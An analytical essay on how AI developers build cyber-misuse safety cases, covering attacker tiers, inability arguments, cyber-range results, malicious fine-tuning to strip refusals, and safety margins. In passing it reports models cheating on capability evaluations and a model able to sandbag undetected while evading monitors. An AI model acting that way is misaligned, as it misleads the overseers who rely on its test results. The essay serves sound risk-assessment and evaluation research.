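For each scenario, the company specifies the attacker, the flaws exploited, the techniques, the stage of the attack and the likely damage. It then looks for bottlenecks, which are the steps that hold the attacker back and at which a model's help would matter most. The Forum also tells companies to revise this analysis as they learn how attackers are using AI. But the guidance doesn't set attacker budgets or team sizes, so two companies can follow it and specify different attackers.

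The Forum reports that the frameworks its member developers use to manage severe risks mostly converge on two cyber thresholds. A model meets the first if it enables people with limited expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. The frameworks generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although the Forum concedes that these attackers may be able to do the greatest harm.

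It suggests that such attackers might matter less because they may get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms. Neither reason is very convincing. If Anthropic was right to attribute the GTG-1002 campaign to a state-sponsored group, at least one such group had already found the tools valuable enough to use. A state that follows norms against shutting down foreign hospitals may still steal secrets, and a developer can't assume that every capable state follows those norms.

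### Which attackers the developers name

The Forum's report quotes each member's cyber threshold as it stood in February 2026. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Neither this threshold nor the higher one, "Critical", mentions an attacker. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't either, and covers a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

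Some other Forum members describe the attacker more specifically. Amazon's threshold describes a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Microsoft's most severe level includes help that enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to use new strategies against hardened targets, which makes it an exception to the Forum's generalisation about skilled attackers.

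OpenAI's approach makes some sense for highly autonomous models. If a model can run a whole attack from a one-line instruction, the attacker's skill hardly matters. But "existing bottlenecks" depend on who is attacking. A novice may be unable to write an exploit, while an intelligence agency may have plenty of exploits but too few people to run operations. A model that removed only the agency's bottleneck could look harmless in a test designed around the novice.

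Google DeepMind's wording appears to cover all attackers, because expected harm includes harm caused by states. But to estimate that harm, the company must assume how many attackers of each kind there are and what they could do without the model. Because the threshold doesn't specify an attacker, these assumptions go into the risk estimate, where someone who reads only the threshold won't see them.

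In the Forum's report, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", again without specifying an attacker. Eleven days later, Anthropic brought in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July. It sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems and one for automated research. None covers cyber misuse. The threshold changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also concern AI research and biological and chemical weapons.

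Anthropic does name attackers for these other dangers, and it names stronger ones as models become more capable. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, they are people with basic technical backgrounds. For new kinds, they are well-resourced teams, which might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. Once models can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue that its models won't much increase the chance of catastrophic harm from any user, even one who has the support of a leading state. Such harm seems to include catastrophic cyberattacks. However, Anthropic makes this recommendation to the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

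The policy also deliberately excludes some attackers. Companies or states bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This exclusion is based on a judgement that the regime would restrain them, not on their skill.

Anthropic explains the policy's narrow scope only in general terms, saying it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It handles legal duties in separate documents, including a "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who calls this framework weaker than the main policy. Although the policy has no cyber threshold, Anthropic does have cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocks many cyber requests by default and relaxes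 the blocks for security professionals it has approved.

A developer may name a strong attacker but test against a weaker one. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of becoming better at finding ways past its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. It hoped this would help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison on classifiers for biological weapons. The comparison is useful evidence about bounty participants, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a state, and it did not involve cyber misuse.

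### How nuclear regulators fix the attacker

A regulator, not the operator, decides which attackers a nuclear power plant must be able to defeat, and describes them in a design basis threat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes an outline of this threat. It describes attackers who are well trained and willing to die, carry automatic weapons and may have help from an insider. The plant must also prepare for vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission tells operators the exact number of attackers and which weapons they carry, but keeps these details from the public. It also stages mock assaults to test the plants' defences.

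The state takes responsibility for stronger attackers. Under a 1967 rule, US operators need not design their nuclear plants to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States". The question arose over a plant planned in Florida, within reach of Cuba. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commission toughened its design basis threat but did not add a hijacked airliner, leaving that threat mainly to airport security and the armed forces.

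AI developers would benefit considerably from a similar arrangement. Officials with access to intelligence could choose which attackers a developer must defend against, and developers could no longer compete by choosing weaker ones. Currently, no regulator makes this choice for AI companies, so each makes its own. Anthropic itself argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

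A regulator could still choose badly which attackers count. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised how the nuclear commission had consulted plant operators about its revised threat. It said the process made it look as though the commission had based the threat on what the industry thought feasible to defend against. An AI regulator that depended on developers for technical advice could face the same pressure.

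It would be even harder for the state to take responsibility for everything above the line. Soldiers can defend a nuclear plant because it stands in one place. In AI misuse, the attacker, the model and the target, such as a water company, may each be in a different country, and the developer may be the only one who sees the attacker's requests and can refuse them. A government that promised to deal with stronger attackers would have to protect every target they might choose. RAND concluded from a US threat assessment that the country's critical infrastructure is not consistently secure against foreign states, so the US government could not keep that promise now.

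The nuclear arrangement fits better where there is a specific asset to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's security levels for model weights to the know-how behind AI models, and find that companies may need government help to reach the highest levels. Governments can also help decide who gets access. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic works with the US government to review each applicant for its least restricted cyber tier, which is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Reviewing legitimate users is still a much smaller role than taking responsibility for the attackers who get through.

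An AI regulator would also have to revise its description of the attacker more often than a nuclear regulator does, because a model, unlike a nuclear plant, may make attackers more capable. Once attackers can use a new model, the earlier description of what they can do without the next model is out of date.

### Does a tier hide what the developer doesn't know?

Sceptics can object that a tier merely replaces missing knowledge about attackers with a definition. The developer of the water-supply model doesn't know how much money attackers will spend, so it defines its attacker as someone who spends $1,000, and nobody can refute that because it is a definition. The developer can then show that the model gives such a person no meaningful help, and readers may conclude that the water supply is safe when they have only learned that it is safe from people who fit the definition.

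Real attackers also combine traits from different tiers. After the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, a novice with no budget could use a state's exploits. Such a person has the staff and money of an OC1 attacker but some of the tools of an OC5 attacker, so neither tier is a good basis for predicting what a model would add.

The objection is most serious for the top tier, OC5, which is in effect a label for whatever capabilities the best attackers have. Its definition limits staff and money but describes expertise only as "years ahead" of what the public knows, without saying how many years or in what. RAND assumes that states have attack methods unknown to security experts. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Its experts also agreed less about what OC4 and OC5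 attackers can do than about the lower levels.

The argument for tiers is that a fixed attacker makes the safety case testable. A developer can recruit data analysts, give each of them $1,000, several weeks and the model, and see how far they get. If they succeed, the claim that such attackers would fail is false. Without a definition, the developer could dismiss any successful attack by saying the attacker was unrealistically skilled, and a critic could dismiss any failed one by saying a better attacker might have succeeded. A definition also lets outsiders dispute specific assumptions. For example, a police officer who knows that criminals routinely spend $50,000 on such attacks can point out that the $1,000 budget is too low.

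This reply is convincing for the lower tiers, where the developer can find people who resemble the attacker, but it is much weaker for OC5. The developer could raise a large budget and hire excellent hackers, but outside government it cannot hire people who know a state's secret methods.

A testable definition can also describe the wrong attacker, so to justify its choice the developer needs a second claim about everyone the definition leaves out. In the water-supply example, the developer would have to argue that criminal groups and states gain little from the model, that somebody else will stop them, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. A US nuclear operator can cite the rule that makes foreign enemies the government's responsibility, but an AI developer has no such rule. If its safety case covers only the analyst, nobody has argued that the model is safe in the hands of anyone stronger.

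## Arguing from the easiest attacks that the model cannot help

A developer that tests how much its model helps a data analyst still needs a reason to think that stronger attackers would gain nothing from it. In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues infer that they wouldn't from the model's failure to help with the easiest attacks.

### From the objective to a test score

The template starts from the objective that the released model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Goemans and colleagues state this without a probability because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for advanced AI. They then divide the risk by field, including cyber misuse, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The template covers only cyber misuse.

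Goemans and colleagues next divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Conventional attacks use techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", so a developer can list the important ones and test the model on them. Novel attacks would use future AI abilities in ways that nobody yet knows. The developer can't write a test for those, so it watches for them after release and prepares a response. According to Goemans and colleagues, no language model had led to a novel attack as of 2024.

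For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. Methods include finding and exploiting software flaws, writing malware, and spear phishing (sending deceptive messages tailored to the recipient). Targets range from poorly defended ones to infrastructure with constantly updated defences. Seven tiers of attacker, three methods and three kinds of target would already produce 63 risk models, which is a lot to test properly.

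Goemans and colleagues work through one risk model in full. The claim, illustrated by the example of the analyst and the water supply, is that the AI model cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim is false if the AI model makes the analyst as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the template's name for the junior professional.

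To make the claim testable, the developer uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises as a proxy, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The first set starts with known flaws that the solver has to locate from a short description, moves on to flaws that existing scanning tools can find, and ends with complex new flaws that those tools miss. The second includes attacks on websites and operating systems.

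Each set of exercises needs a pass mark. Ideally, the developer sets it by asking real analysts and apprentices to try the exercises with only internet search. If the analysts solve 20% of them and the apprentices 45%, the claim holds as long as analysts using the model solve no more than 45%.

Goemans and colleagues caution that study participants may lack a real attacker's motivation. If the apprentices make little effort, the pass mark will be too low and the developer will be overcautious, but if the analysts using the model make little effort, the developer will miss some of the uplift.

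The last step is to run the evaluation. The developer can have people work through the exercises with the model in a chat window, let the model work alone as an agent, or run it as an agent with occasional human guidance. A developer that tests only the chat window would miss what a skilled attacker could do with an agent. The developer also has to argue that it drew out the model's full ability, and that claim has its own defeaters.

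### From easy attacks to hard ones

Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which accompanied their template, gives the same reason: a system that can't manage the easiest risky actions is very likely to fail at more difficult ones.

Attacks can be difficult in many ways. A model's failure to help with easy attacks shows that it can't help with harder ones only if the order of difficulty is the same for everyone. If phishing a clerk is easier for the analyst than sabotaging a pump, it must also be easier for a criminal group, a state and the model.

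Some evidence suggests that models tend to find the same tasks hard as people do, with exceptions. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 exercises that experts had graded by difficulty. It solved 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It also solved the other two, which only checked that it could follow instructions. Its success rate fell as the graded difficulty rose, but it solved one hard exercise while failing four easy ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

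Goemans and colleagues say only that help with harder attacks is "unlikely", which allows for a few exceptions. But attackers don't choose tasks at random, and one who discovers that the model is unusually good at something will use it for that.

The order can also differ between attackers. Suppose an attack on the water company has four steps: find a flaw, exploit it, stay hidden in the network, and sabotage the pumps. The analyst has a 10% chance at each step. A skilled team has a 90% chance at every step except staying hidden, where its chance is also 10%. If the steps are independent, the analyst succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the team about 7 times in 100.

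Now suppose a model is poor at everything except hiding, and raises anyone's chance at that step to 60%. The analyst's chance of success rises to 6 in 10,000, which is still negligible, while the team's rises to 44 in 100. The exercises in the worked claim cover only finding and exploiting flaws, where this model adds nothing, so the model passes. The developer would be wrong to infer from this that stronger attackers gain nothing either, because the model makes a rare attack succeed almost half the time. The team's attack is harder overall, but it requires less help from the model because the team can do the other steps itself.

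A developer could fix this by testing every step separately if it knew which steps skilled attackers are missing, but such attackers hide that information.

The best experiment on who gains most from a model gives the template some support. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attack chains, half of them with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants.

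If weaker attackers do gain more, it makes sense to test them first. But the differences in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains with or without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about what skilled people gain on difficult attacks. The study was about lower-skilled attackers, so none of the participants represented a state's specialists.

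### Methods that nobody has published

Goemans and colleagues attach their defeater about secret attack methods to the developer's choice of risk models. If the developer could add these methods to its list, it might find an easier attack, but the easiest attack could not become harder. Not knowing about them can therefore only lead the developer to overestimate how difficult it is to cause serious harm.

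The defeater is usually a weak objection to the worked claim, because the analyst can't use a state's secret method unless it leaks, as EternalBlue did. It is much stronger against a claim about a state that already has such a method, because the developer's list of attacks may then be wrong from the start.

Secret methods also cause a problem one level higher, where the template divides attacks into conventional and novel. Goemans and colleagues' definitions leave some attacks out of both categories, although they treat the two as opposites that must logically cover every possible attack. For example, if a state has quietly used a method since 2015, that method is not conventional, because outsiders don't understand it well. It is not novel either, because it isn't a future attack based on speculative AI abilities.

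The developer's evidence is weak whichever category it chooses. If the method counts as conventional, the developer should test the model on it, but doesn't know it exists. If the method counts as novel, the developer relies on monitoring to detect something the state has kept hidden for years. The developer could close the logical gap by defining a novel attack as anything missing from its list, but it would know no more about the attack than before.

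To reduce the danger, Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, though secrecy limits what these can offer.

### Looking for the costly steps

Google DeepMind's method starts with the cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could let attackers with fewer resources carry out stages that previously only well-resourced attackers could. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take experts months. Rodriguez and colleagues propose to choose a "basket" of typical attacks and measure its cost again as models improve, much as economists track inflation.

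To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type, using timelines of real breaches and expert estimates of how much each stage had cost the attackers. They selected 50 unpublished exercises for these bottlenecks from the security firm Pattern Labs. The final stage combines the results into a score for how far the model could lower the cost of attacks.

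This approach could catch the model that helps the skilled team hide. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a somewhat similar profile. It succeeded 40% of the time at operational security, which includes evading detection, and only 6.25% of the time at exploiting flaws. A developer that used only the two sets of exercises in the worked claim would have missed what this model did best. Rodriguez and colleagues found that current evaluations often overlook such skills. They still judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

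Measuring the time and money an attack takes can also detect help to the best-resourced states, which the template's measure of uplift cannot. If a model cuts a state's search for a zero-day from six months to one, it saves five months, which the state could use to look for more.

One weakness of this method is that costs are harder to measure than test scores. Rodriguez and colleagues mainly report success rates and use them to estimate where costs might fall. To convert a 40% success rate into a change in cost, they would need to know what the same work costs an attacker now. They also allowed the model only 30 commands per exercise, fewer than a patient attacker would use.

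A more basic problem is that the bottlenecks are identified from detected attacks. A state with a secret way around an expensive stage may have a different bottleneck, which breach records won't show. Bottlenecks also differ between known attackers, so an average can mislead.

Rodriguez and colleagues also don't specify how large a fall in cost would be unacceptable. They designed the method mainly to show defenders where to concentrate. A developer could use it to choose which steps to test in an inability argument, but would still have to decide what result counts as safe.

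### A network attack in 32 steps

The inability argument now fails for the strongest models even if attackers are ordinary and use known methods, because these models pass the tests that the argument depends on them failing. The clearest evidence comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

AISI built the range called "The Last Ones" because ordinary exercises test one skill at a time, while real attackers have to chain many steps together. The range is a corporate network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must then find its way around, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human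 expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The pass mark in the worked claim is only a junior professional's score.

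In the same evaluation, Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A developer might have cited this as evidence that the model couldn't attack a water company's pumps. AISI advised against that reading because the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the range and never showed what it could do with the industrial part.

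In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An inability argument based on the April failure would have been out of date within weeks, even though the model's name had not changed.

Even ten failures in ten attempts would be weak evidence that a model cannot do a task, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts will fail ten in a row about 6% of the time. The token limit also makes these results a minimum, since AISI found that scores were still rising as the models approached 100 million tokens.

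A developer could object that the ranges are easier than real networks, and AISI agrees. No defenders respond to the attack, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts inside the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can get a good score without having the skill the evaluation was meant to measure.

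These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos Preview could shut down a well-protected water supply. The inability argument still fails, because the developer has to show that the model cannot help and can no longer cite failed tests as evidence. The developer could build a new argument on harder ranges with active defenders, which AISI plans to develop. But if the model fails only against well-defended targets, the developer can no longer reason from easy attacks to hard ones, because the model can already carry out the easy attacks, those on poorly defended targets.

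Starting inside the network is also a smaller concession than it seems, because a novice such as the template's disgruntled worker may already have a password.

A second piece of evidence concerns people with no expertise. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the exercises from RAND's trial to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The harder exercises had defeated nearly all the trial's participants, but Claude Code solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

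The trial suggested that models gave novices little reliable help, and its data collection ended only in January 2026. By April, a novice who could install Claude Code could do what technically trained people with a chatbot had failed to do in eight hours. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. A developer that relied on the trial to show that its chatbot was safe would have learned little about the same model running as an agent.

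### Where inability can still be argued

AISI expected the argument to weaken in this way. When it published the template in November 2024, it wrote that the argument was good for systems with low enough capabilities, and that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the thresholds. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are well past that point, and so is Opus 4.6, given RAND's results.

The line is harder to draw among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model's inability to help with an attack matters most for these models because their developers can't rely on most safeguards. Users can often remove a model's training to refuse requests, and developers can't monitor or withdraw private copies. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for more foresight in safety cases for these models.

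AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models in July 2026. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Opus 4.6. It would therefore probably solve many of the exercises that Opus 4.6 solved for RAND, so its developer could hardly claim that it gives novices no help. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range but matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks.

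A developer looking only at the range results might argue that DeepSeek V4-Pro is safe because it can't finish an attack. This would again overlook the skilled team, which needs help with one step and can do the rest itself. AISI also couldn't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked the security skill for a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. If planning is the problem, an experienced attacker could supply the plan.

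Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a closer case. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, found it significantly below the leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, against 76.2% for the leading US models, and never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks. But it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

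One success in ten is more worrying when attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that a full run on the range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so the analyst's $1,000 would pay for 21 runs. If Kimi K3 cost the same and its true success rate were one in ten, the analyst would have an 89% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the early failures might alert the defenders.

The argument is still reasonable for models that do badly at every step when they run as agents without safeguards, which probably includes many older and smaller models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a plausible example if the attacker is a novice, but a less certain one if the attacker is an experienced team, because the model is skilled at evading detection. The evidence is incomplete for the 2025 models in RAND's trial. An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, but the participants used these models as chatbots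 with safeguards on, and half of those with AI access met refusals.

Fewer new open-weight models are likely to qualify. AISI found that the best ones now trail closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls. Once the weights are public, Z.ai can't stop users from removing those controls.

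## Testing harder than the attacker could, and leaving a margin

For an inability argument, developers try to make their testers stronger than the attackers. If the testers draw out at least as much of the model's ability as any attacker the safety case covers, their best result is an upper limit on what those attackers can achieve, even if the developer does not know how the attackers work. Because the testers may fall short, a developer can also leave a safety margin between the measured capability and the level it judges dangerous.

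### The testers' advantages

Refusals lower test scores, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safety training and refuses nothing. An attacker who reaches the released model over the internet has to get around its refusals first.

Testers can also fine-tune the model, training it further on tasks from the field they are testing. They can give it custom tools, such as debuggers and a web browser, and write software that lets it plan, run commands and correct its mistakes. They can usually afford more computing power than an amateur, so they can let the model reason for longer or retry a task many times.

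Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers but ask for the best available methods for sophisticated ones. For sophisticated attackers, testers improve the prompts, software and training over several rounds, stopping when the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more work brings little improvement. They also check public leaderboards for methods they have missed and give an independent reviewer the records of individual runs.

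This stopping rule can mislead. Scores may stop improving because the model has reached its limit or because the testers have run out of ideas, and the scores look the same in both cases.

The advantages also disappear if attackers obtain the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers are then on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users can fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful work. A developer that plans to publish its weights can still test first and may spend more than most attackers, but attackers can make any version of the model that the developer has.

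### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI dealt with this problem in August 2025 by playing the attacker before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect training data and might spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. On RAND's scale, that sum exceeds the entire budget of an OC3 operation, fits within that of an OC4 operation and is at most a hundredth of that of an OC5 operation.

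The researchers first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities.

The researchers then trained the model to hack. It practised on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, many at high-school or college level, using security tools and a web browser. Many solutions are online, so the researchers blocked the websites that contained them. They held back the professional-level exercises for the final test, along with five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

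The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be well below its "High" threshold for cyber capability. The extra training raised gpt-oss's score on the professional exercises slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the tests. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, even after this training.

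In biology, the same approach improved scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and made good use of the browser. Neither change helped in the cyber tests. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and 74% of the time the trained version didn't try to browse. It failed mainly through general errors, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a small amount of extra training on hacking made little difference.

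They also tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional exercises at least once. An attacker searching a private copy of source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. On a live network, hundreds of failures would probably alert the defenders, so the model may be more useful for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

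The study is good evidence about a wealthy attacker who uses methods like OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence about a state, because the training exercises included no real zero-days, a gap Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. They add that their software was simple and that other researchers got better results by having a model delegate work to copies of itself.

The method has since entered guidance for developers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models. It extends the idea to other ways of altering a model, such as editing its weights directly or merging it with another model. This guidance doesn't repeat OpenAI's experiment on a newer model.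 The gpt-oss result can't replace such a test, because later open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are much stronger at cyber tasks.

### What the testers may lack

Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for the claim that testers have matched a sophisticated attacker: undisclosed improvements and a state's private training data.

Private data matters because reinforcement learning needs many tasks that resemble the real work and have answers a computer can check. A state with several hundred unpublished flaws, and a working exploit for each, has such a collection. OpenAI's researchers had to use student exercises, and nobody outside the state can say how much better a model would become if it were trained on the state's collection instead.

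Project Naptime, Glazunov and Brand's work on a cybersecurity benchmark, shows how large a hidden improvement can be. The benchmark includes buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data to memory than the program has set aside for it. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of these flaws. With Naptime's software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

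Glazunov and Brand published their method. If an intelligence agency had found it first, the public score would have stayed at 5%, and a developer could have cited that figure in good faith.

The example is less useful for estimating the gap between a serious evaluator and a state. The 5% came from running the benchmark without Naptime's tools, so the example compares light elicitation with determined elicitation. Models have also changed since 2024, when Barnett and Thiergart suggested that elicitation might become easier as developers trained models to work as agents, though they called this very uncertain. Later results fit their suggestion. OpenAI's extra methods added only a few points to gpt-oss's scores, and Claude Code needed only simple prompts to solve every exercise in RAND's trial. An ordinary tester may therefore miss less of a modern model's capability than of GPT-4 Turbo's.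 A state's private data would still be an advantage, even with a model that is easy to use.

A model could also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in the models of 2024. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can underperform on purpose without detection when testers push it to evade their monitors. This ability under instruction doesn't show that Astra held back in its cyber tests, but it makes a low score from such a model harder to trust.

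### Why a failed test sets no upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing can establish the most a model can do. A model that completes an attack certainly has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed with more training, different software or a new way of using it, and no principled method can rule this out. They add that a model may be partly competent at each step of a task and get what it lacks from information in its prompt. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do. In Astra's system card, OpenAI likewise describes its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

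Barnett and Thiergart also give the best reply on behalf of misuse safety cases, which is that evaluators need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out of a model. Suppose a model could in principle solve 90% of a set of exercises, but the best testers get it to solve 20% and the best attackers would get it to solve 30%. The difference between the testers' 20% and the attackers' 30% matters for misuse, while the 90% doesn't because nobody can reach it.

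This reply works for amateurs, because a developer can compare its testers with them, but not for states, whose methods are secret.

A safety case also has to specify a date. Testers may have a few weeks before a release, whereas attackers who hold the weights can keep trying for years, with methods that nobody has invented yet. They could also have a newer model write better software for the older one. A developer that keeps control of its model can repeat the tests whenever a better method appears, and restrict the model if the result is bad. Once it has published the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can't do much about a bad result.

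### Leaving a margin

Suppose a developer judges that a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 50% of a set of exercises, and its testers get the model to solve 20%. If an attacker has a secret method that doubles the score, the model reaches 40%, still below the 50% threshold. If the method triples the score, the model reaches 60% and the safety case fails. The margin covers any hidden method that improves the score by a factor of less than 2.5.

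Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds of this kind as a response to both of their defeaters. Such thresholds suit unknown capabilities because the developer can set them without knowing what the attacker's advantage is, as long as it has some idea of how large that advantage is.

Small advantages can combine into a large one. If private training data, better software and more computing power each raise the score by a factor of 1.5, and their effects multiply, the score rises by a factor of about 3.4. The margin in the example would easily cover any one of these advantages, but with all three the model would score 67%.

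A developer could justify its margin by pointing to past improvements, but these vary widely. OpenAI's training barely changed gpt-oss's cyber scores, while Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's by a factor of 14 with a single attempt and 20 with several. If the danger line were 50%, a developer that wanted to allow for a twentyfold improvement could release only models that score below 2.5%, and few capable models would score that low.

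A developer could instead measure the effect of an advantage. It could give one team of testers only public data and another a private stock of vulnerabilities, perhaps lent by a government, and compare their results. It could also test the model with computing budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000 and extrapolate to what a state could spend. Both experiments would provide some evidence for the size of the margin, but they wouldn't show the effect of a method that the testers don't have. The extrapolation could also be too low if a larger budget made a new strategy possible.

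The choice of scale also matters. A margin defined as a multiple of the score doesn't work near the top of a percentage scale, because a score of 60% can't double. At the bottom, gpt-oss's 0% on the cyber ranges would pass with any such margin, because any multiple of zero is zero. The score would also be 0% whether the model failed at the first step or the last. Counting completed steps would be more informative, as would finding out how many hints the model needs.

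For some errors, a developer can use a conservative bound, an estimate chosen to overstate the danger rather than understate it. OpenAI does this with refusals in its biology tests. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, well below the 80% that experts achieved, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the experts' score. This works because the testers can count the refusals, which they can't do for attack methods they didn't think of.

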